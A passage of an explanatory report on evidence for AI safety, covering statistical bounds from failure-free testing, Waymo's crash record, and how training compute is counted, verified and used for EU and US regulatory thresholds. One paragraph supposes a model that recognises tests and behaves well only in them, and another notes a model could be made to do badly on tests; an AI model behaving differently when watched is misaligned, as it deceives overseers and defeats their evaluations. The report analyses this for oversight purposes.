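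The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, avoids this by using exact probabilities. For two failures in 50 trials, it runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The upper end is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would have a 2.5% chance. A developer with this result could not claim to have met a 10% limit, even though the observed rate was 4%.

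The rule of three uses a one-sided 95% bound, because a tester checking a limit needs only the upper bound. At that confidence level, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The tester must choose the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials after each failure until the result meets the limit will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

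### How many miles driverless cars need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

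That minimum assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Stricter goals also require many more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a goal of half the human rate, with a safety factor of two, requires 844 million failure-free miles.

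Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, they thought a few million miles could be enough. Both conclusions have held up. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), researchers reported an 80% lower rate of injury crashes by the time Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver.

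Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes, approximately | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range, approximately |
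|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the ranges are exact intervals around those counts that treat the human crash rate as known. Waymo's own method also allows for uncertainty in the human rate. It treats each crash, whether by Waymo or a human driver, as a trial and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for Waymo's share of the crashes. If Waymo and human drivers crashed equally often per mile, that share would match Waymo's share of the miles. Human drivers cover so many miles that uncertainty about their rate hardly changes the result.

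The data are now good enough to judge serious injuries but not deaths. There have been only about three serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had far more. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a record of no deaths would only just bring the upper bound on Waymo's death rate down to the human rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for slow city streets. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths and does not report them separately.

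### What the intervals leave out

The ranges in the table cover only chance, not mistakes in the comparison, which can be larger. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to a little over 500. Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. "At least" allows for crashes that hurt several people, but not for uncertainty about how many crashes human drivers would have had.

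When counts are small, a few crashes of unknown severity can also change the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms this, and otherwise lists the severity as unknown. If three crashes with missing reports turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90% instead of 95%.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. National statistics usually count crashes, while a robotaxi company counts how often its own cars are in one. In 2022 the American rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the first number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

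The choice of comparison group is partly a value judgement. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a regulator might reasonably want a robotaxi to match a sober and attentive driver. Nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars do not seem to explain much of the gap.

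Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison probably favours humans, since people often fail to report crashes that they should. The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

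The researchers could not do the same for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage, and American law does not require it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the types of crash each company has, which does not show how often they happen. A regulator that set a limit on crashes per mile today could therefore check it only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

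All this evidence came after Waymo put its cars on public roads. Waymo uses a separate internal review, which includes simulations, to decide whether each new version of its software is safe enough to release, and it treats the crash record as a later check. There may be no other way to collect this evidence, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, waiting for proof would lead to more deaths. But releasing the cars first means that the public bears part of the risk of collecting the evidence, and the first riders and pedestrians have to rely on the company's judgement.

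### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Robotaxis are unusually well suited to this kind of testing. They do one job, on streets where people have driven and crashed for a century, and a collision is usually easy to recognise. Most of the assumptions behind the rule of three don't hold for a general-purpose AI model.

The rule applies only to trials that resemble real use. Waymo's miles are real use, but developers usually have to write or select test questions for a model. If a model answers 3,000 questions without a harmful error, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for questions of that kind. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind that nobody thought to include, and that the model fails on a fifth of them. Those requests alone produce a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the bound. This mismatch affects even narrow systems, so a hospital has to test mammography software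 on its own patients. The rule also requires independent trials. If the 3,000 questions are 30 rewordings of each of 100 problems, and the model handles all versions of a problem the same way, the tester has only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%.

Results also depend on how hard somebody tries. Suppose testers make 50 unsuccessful attempts to get a model to give dangerous instructions. At 95% confidence, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, a person who tried 100 times would succeed more than 99% of the time. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,800 unsuccessful attempts, or 58 for each attempt they expect from the attacker. This assumes that the attacker's prompts are no better than the testers'. A clever prompt, better tools or a larger computing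 budget can produce behaviour that never appeared in testing, and more attempts with the old set-up would not reveal it.

A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognise 95% of tests and behave well in those. A developer who ran 3,000 tests would then have an 86% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 5% if the model could not tell tests from real work. Running 20 times as many tests would make up for this, but only if the developer knew how often the model recognised them. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Robotaxis tested on public roads don't have a comparable problem, because they are already doing their real job.

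Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Developers retrain models, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools, and customers can make further changes. Strictly speaking, each change resets the count of clean trials to zero. Waymo's figures also have this weakness, because they combine many software versions. Waymo argues that separating the versions would leave too few miles to analyse, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. This defence is fair for a car whose task stays the same, but weaker for a model that could only answer questions when tested and can now send emails and run programs. Developers can easily repeat old tests after each update, but those tests may not cover the new abilities.

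### Falling back on proxies

When harm is too rare to measure, regulators and companies have to rely on proxies. In the driverless-car data, for example, injury crashes serve as a proxy for deaths, which is sensible because many of the same mistakes cause both. The proxy would fail for a car that rarely crashed but usually killed someone when it did.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of software reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety requirements, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

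The same paper quotes a document on reliability models that gives no guidance on predicting failures from a program's structure or the rate at which engineers find defects, because the methods available at the time did not produce results that deserved confidence. Any proxy for rare harm has the same basic problem, since checking how well it predicts failures requires a record of failures, and the proxy is used because that record is lacking.

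For general-purpose AI models, the main proxies are capability and training compute.

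## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the total number of operations in a training run, either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from how many chips they used and for how long.

### Counting from the model's design

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that the training software adjusts. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, called a forward pass. This uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer the software calculates both how to change that layer's parameters and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. The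 total is six operations per parameter per token. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few very large models with enough published detail to check this. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

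The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a more detailed count for the same model of 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 7% higher than the formula's result. The chip maker NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, which would come to 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> over the whole training run.

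Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the formula the standard approximation and counts only the active parameters of such models. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token therefore takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 40 billion.

### Counting from the hardware

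The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Meta reports that training the model took 30.84 million hours of chip time on NVIDIA's H100. That equals 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used at once. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision that Meta used. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta achieved 38% to 43% of the peak, depending on the stage of training. At 41%, the result is

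(30.84 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is 19% more than the simple formula gives. Restarts probably used some of the chip time, since Meta lists more than 400 interruptions, mostly from faulty hardware.

The two methods are not fully independent. To work out the share of the peak, engineers usually estimate from the model's design how many operations each batch of text needs, then divide by what the chips could have done in the time the batch took. A wrong parameter count would therefore distort both results. But the hardware method also uses a separate record of chips and hours, which is harder to get wrong by accident.

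It also requires the peak speed for the precision used in training. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, about twice its 16-bit speed, so using the wrong figure would double or halve the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

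Llama's two estimates agree better than most. Across 23 models with enough published information for both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission lets developers use either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> and so crossed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Errors of this size matter only near a threshold, and the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024.

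### Why regulators use compute as a proxy

The main scientific reason for basing thresholds on training compute is scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and it has fallen fairly smoothly and predictably as compute has increased.

To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained small models with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and found the best balance between model size and amount of data at each level of compute. It then extrapolated to a training run with 3,800 times as much compute. The fitted curve gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion.

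A regulator cares about loss only if it indicates what a model can do. Meta's researchers also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used compute to predict how likely the model would be to produce the right answers, then converted that likelihood into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low. But they warned that scaling laws usually predict loss, not test scores, and can be unreliable when they are based on small training runs.

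Compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than it predicts any one ability. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% more compute. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. This is a serious weakness in a threshold meant to catch dangerous models, because a single ability, such as designing a pathogen, may be enough to make a model dangerous.

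Regulators accept the weakness because compute has practical advantages, which Heim and Koessler (2024) set out in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. One is that developers can forecast how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance. The European Commission expects developers to estimate this amount before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers can be confident that a model will cross it by the time they commit the chips, up to two weeks before training begins.

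Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10<sup>26</sup> about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the main run. A high threshold therefore exempts most small companies and university researchers.

Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders can check compute to some extent, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses without seeing the model or its data.

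### What belongs in the total

The EU's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, so developers need to know which work to include. Most compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces the behavior that led to success.

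Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and companies would otherwise have to measure again every time anyone fine-tuned a model. The second reason weakened soon afterwards, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. Heim and Koessler noted that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they preferred to detect these gains by testing what the finished model can do.

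A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed a broader rule, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

The second condition matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, while training on that move took about 10<sup>11</sup>, so a rule that counted only parameter updates would omit more than 99% of the compute. The same problem can arise when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, because those models also generate many attempts.

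Under the AI Act's preamble, the total includes activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines match Erben and colleagues' approach on most activities, but not all.

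| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, including the model's attempts | Counts, except for training a separate model that scores the attempts |
| Writing synthetic data | Does not count if the data could train other models | Counts, including discarded text, unless the data is public |
| Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one | Running the larger model during training counts, but not training it | Training the larger model does not count; running it to write private data does |
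| Merging models | A shared starting model counts once, plus the separate training of each version | Training all the combined parameters counts |
| Discarded experiments | Do not count | Do not count if people only learned lessons from them |

Whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can depend on how synthetic data is counted. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To produce some of this text, the company generates 2.5 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model and keeps the best tenth. Generation requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If all of this compute is counted, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold.

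The total is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> under the rule from Erben and colleagues, which excludes the compute spent on the text because the text could also train other models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold. If the company counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so whether the model crosses the threshold also depends on whether the company counts the discarded text.

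Erben and colleagues had good practical reasons to leave synthetic data out. It is hard to tell which model wrote a piece of text, and counting synthetic data would give a company that generates its own a higher total than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledged that the Act's preamble names synthetic data, which makes the exclusion hard to reconcile with the law. The Commission's exception for public data also has a drawback, because the company in the example could get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, although this would also give the data to its competitors.

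Combining models can make a much larger difference to the count. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They recommend counting only the largest model's compute, because the combination may be no more capable than its parts. That gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whereas the Commission requires adding up the training of all the combined parameters, which gives 10<sup>26</sup>. A combination of four models trained with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each would cross the EU's threshold under the Commission's method but not under theirs. Erben and colleagues admit that their method could let developers hide compute by joining many models of similar size.

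Under both sets of rules, when a small model learns from a larger one through distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, even if it was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Neither set of rules counts compute used after release, so a developer can get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer without adding to the total.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for an entire model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cut-off is a third of that threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A company that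 knew the original figure for Llama could use almost four times as much compute to modify it, without being treated as the provider of a new model, as one that could not find out or estimate the figure.

### How regulators can check the figures

A developer could evade a threshold by underreporting compute or by keeping a training run secret. To make underreporting harder, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both counts and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Llama 3.1 405B, the mean would be about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold mismatch as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. The European Commission's guidelines require only one estimate and a description of the method.

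Comparing a compute count based on training tokens with one based on chip hours would catch careless mistakes better than fraud, because the developer supplies both figures and could lower them by the same proportion. A regulator could also compare the chips' estimated electricity use with the amount the data centre bought. At 700 watts each, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 22 gigawatt-hours.

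Cloud companies can provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. For billing and maintenance, they record how many chips a customer rents, how the chips are connected and how long they run. These records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer could still split its training between several cloud companies. Some developers, including Meta, train models in their own data centres, so the evidence would come from the developers themselves.

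To find secret training runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for a basic version of this check on foreign customers. Governments could also map large data centres from public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

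A regulator can also use a model's test results to check the compute its developer reported. Scaling laws let the regulator estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally need. If the developer reported far less, the regulator has a reason to ask questions but not proof of underreporting, because better data, better algorithms or distillation could also explain the gap. A developer could also avoid attention by deliberately making its model do badly on the tests.

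Employees may be best placed to expose false figures that match each other. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower rules, which protect people who report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator consider whether staff at AI developers and cloud companies need more protection.

The Act gives the European Commission more power over developers than over third parties who could check their compute figures. The Commission can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act also lets regulators obtain cloud companies' records. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so regulators would often need help from other governments or have to rely on developers volunteering their cloud records.

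The counting rules are also open to challenge. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer that left out the compute used to generate its private synthetic data could argue in court that its model never crossed the threshold, although the Act's preamble would weaken that argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself, but only after finding out that the model crossed the threshold.

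## Where the compute line is set and when it should move

Two thresholds have shaped the debate over training compute: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the United States and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the EU. Neither government published a calculation linking its threshold to a level of risk.

### The origins of 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for either number and treated both as provisional until the Commerce Department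 defined its own criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators have kept using the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

No model in public use was known to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the order came out. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) takes this figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The main threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. The biological threshold was much closer to existing models. According to its developer, ESM3, a protein model from June 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is ten times that threshold.

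The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a draft dated 28 November 2023, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same as the American one. Within two weeks, negotiators had agreed on an Act with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The change determined whether the law would cover any existing model. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and Gemini Ultra both lay between the two values. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

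The European Commission told journalists that the threshold was meant to capture the frontier models of the time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It also claimed that lawmakers had not considered whether the threshold would apply to GPT-4 or Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. Techzine complained in *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* that nobody could tell which companies the strictest rules were for.

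The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a 2025 set of questions and answers, gives a similar reason, that the threshold should capture models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones so far. The Commission puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. This is well above Heim and Koessler's $7 million, which covered only chip rental for the main training run.

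This reason is about how a model ranks against others. It explains why the EU put its threshold just below the leading models of 2023, but not why those models were dangerous enough to regulate or why a model with half as much compute was not.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Objections to compute thresholds began before the EU had adopted one. Google (2023) told lawmakers in October that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable criteria, although it had an obvious interest in avoiding the extra duties. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, later objected on legal grounds that the AI Act originally regulated AI systems according to their use, whatever technology they contained, and that a threshold on compute alone departs from that principle.

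*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the fullest critique. Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She finds no justification for choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> over a higher or lower number. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems already appear in models far below either threshold. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities a model will gain at a given scale, so they cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

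The lack of a jump in risk is not a serious problem by itself. The danger of drink-driving does not jump at 80 milligrams either, but the limit works because more alcohol reliably means more danger. Hooker's more damaging claim is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing, so a fixed threshold soon corresponds to a different level of ability.

Over two years, a public leaderboard of open models showed a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scoring below the best model with fewer. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

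Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference in training compute, because developers can train a small model on more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × N × D gives about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Falcon, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, though it has 22 times as many parameters. Both models were below the EU's threshold, so the Act would have treated them alike. But Llama 3 came out less than eight months after Falcon 180B, and after a few more reductions in compute of that size, a fixed threshold would have little connection to what models can do.

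Heim and Koessler replied in 2024 that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They agree that compute is only a crude proxy for risk, so they think it should serve as a first filter that shows regulators which models to examine and makes companies pay to study their models' risks. The safeguards a model needs should depend on what those studies find. If a law requires precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, developers should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary.

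Both laws mostly fit this description. The US order required reports and protection against theft. The EU law goes further by also requiring developers above its threshold to reduce systemic risks, but what they have to do depends on their own assessment of the model. Heim and Koessler also point out that the alternatives can't serve as a first filter, because developers can't test a model's abilities before training it or count its users before release.

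Their defence deals with false positives better than with false negatives. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, further tests can clear it, but a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't get those tests. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, but the Commission has to notice the model first. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous models are below the threshold, and the evidence on that has changed since 2024.

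### How the proxy has held up since 2024

The clearest example of the EU's compute threshold missing one of the world's best models is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best released model, on tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Post-training brought the total to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half the threshold. A commentator quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold by then, while DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. Many of the models above the threshold were worse than R1.

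Distillation makes such misses more likely, because the counting rules leave out the compute used to train the larger model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, more efficient training and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold.

The total also leaves out the compute used when a model is run, which reasoning models such as o1 rely on. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. Two models with the same training compute can now differ in ability, depending on how long each is allowed to work on a problem.

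Training methods have improved too. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that training runs were still growing faster than efficiency was improving, but they were unsure, because experiments at the scale of frontier models are prohibitively expensive. They also warned that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A regulator could therefore learn of one only after a developer had used it to build a very capable model below the threshold.

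Decentralised training, in which developers spread the work over chips in many places, could make it harder for outsiders to check how much compute a model used, though it has less effect on counting the total. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on chips on three continents. With 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, it took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Training it in a single data centre would have taken the same amount of compute, but no single cloud company could have seen all of the work. If developers can do this with much larger models, regulators will lose one of the main advantages of using compute, which is that outsiders can check it.

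Hooker was therefore right that a fixed number would age quickly. But the models that most worried European officials in 2026 came from the largest developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An open letter to EU leaders warned of dangerous cyberattack abilities in the newest models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos. Neither company publishes its training compute, but their spending suggests that their leading models are almost certainly far above 10<sup>25</sup>. That supports Heim and Koessler's claim that regulators can use compute to identify frontier models, though it is a much worse way to identify later models that reach the same abilities with less compute.

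### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

A regulator that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability has to lower the compute threshold as training methods improve. Suppose it takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model that gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and better methods cut this requirement to a third each year. After two years, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be enough to train such a model.

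Other changes are reasons to raise the threshold. Better methods and cheaper chips also bring more companies above a fixed threshold, including smaller ones that find compliance harder to afford. Regulators can examine only a limited number of models. The EU unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tests repeatedly show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, burdening their developers is also hard to justify.

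Society may also adapt. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once defenders have used a similar model to find and fix them. This reason is weaker than the others, because adaptation takes time and some organisations never adapt. If the number or skill of people who want to misuse models grew faster than defences improved, the threshold should come down instead.

Erben and colleagues would lower the compute threshold only as a last resort. Lowering it to 10<sup>24</sup> would bring in many old models that took that much compute but used worse methods. The regulator would then need another rule to exempt them, such as one based on training date. Erben and colleagues would rather use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and use other rules to deal with abilities that have spread to smaller ones. This keeps the regulator's work manageable. But once smaller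 models can cause a particular danger, a threshold that follows the frontier won't prevent it, so the other rules are necessary.

The law supports both aims. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. Yet its preamble also names easier development of chemical and biological weapons as a danger, and a model that helps with this does not become safer when someone else releases a better one. Article 51 of the *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but does not state whether either should raise or lower the threshold.

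### A fixed, relative or regularly reviewed threshold

An invented timeline shows how the options differ. In year 0, the largest training run uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The largest run then grows fourfold each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level. The relative threshold is always a tenth of the largest run. The reviewed threshold is reset to a tenth of the largest run every two years and doesn't change between reviews.

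| Year | Largest run | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold | Reviewed threshold | Compute that matches a year-0 model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
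| 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Over time, the fixed threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. By year 4 it covers models more than 2,000 times smaller than the largest. It also misses models trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, even though they are more capable than a model trained at the threshold in year 0.

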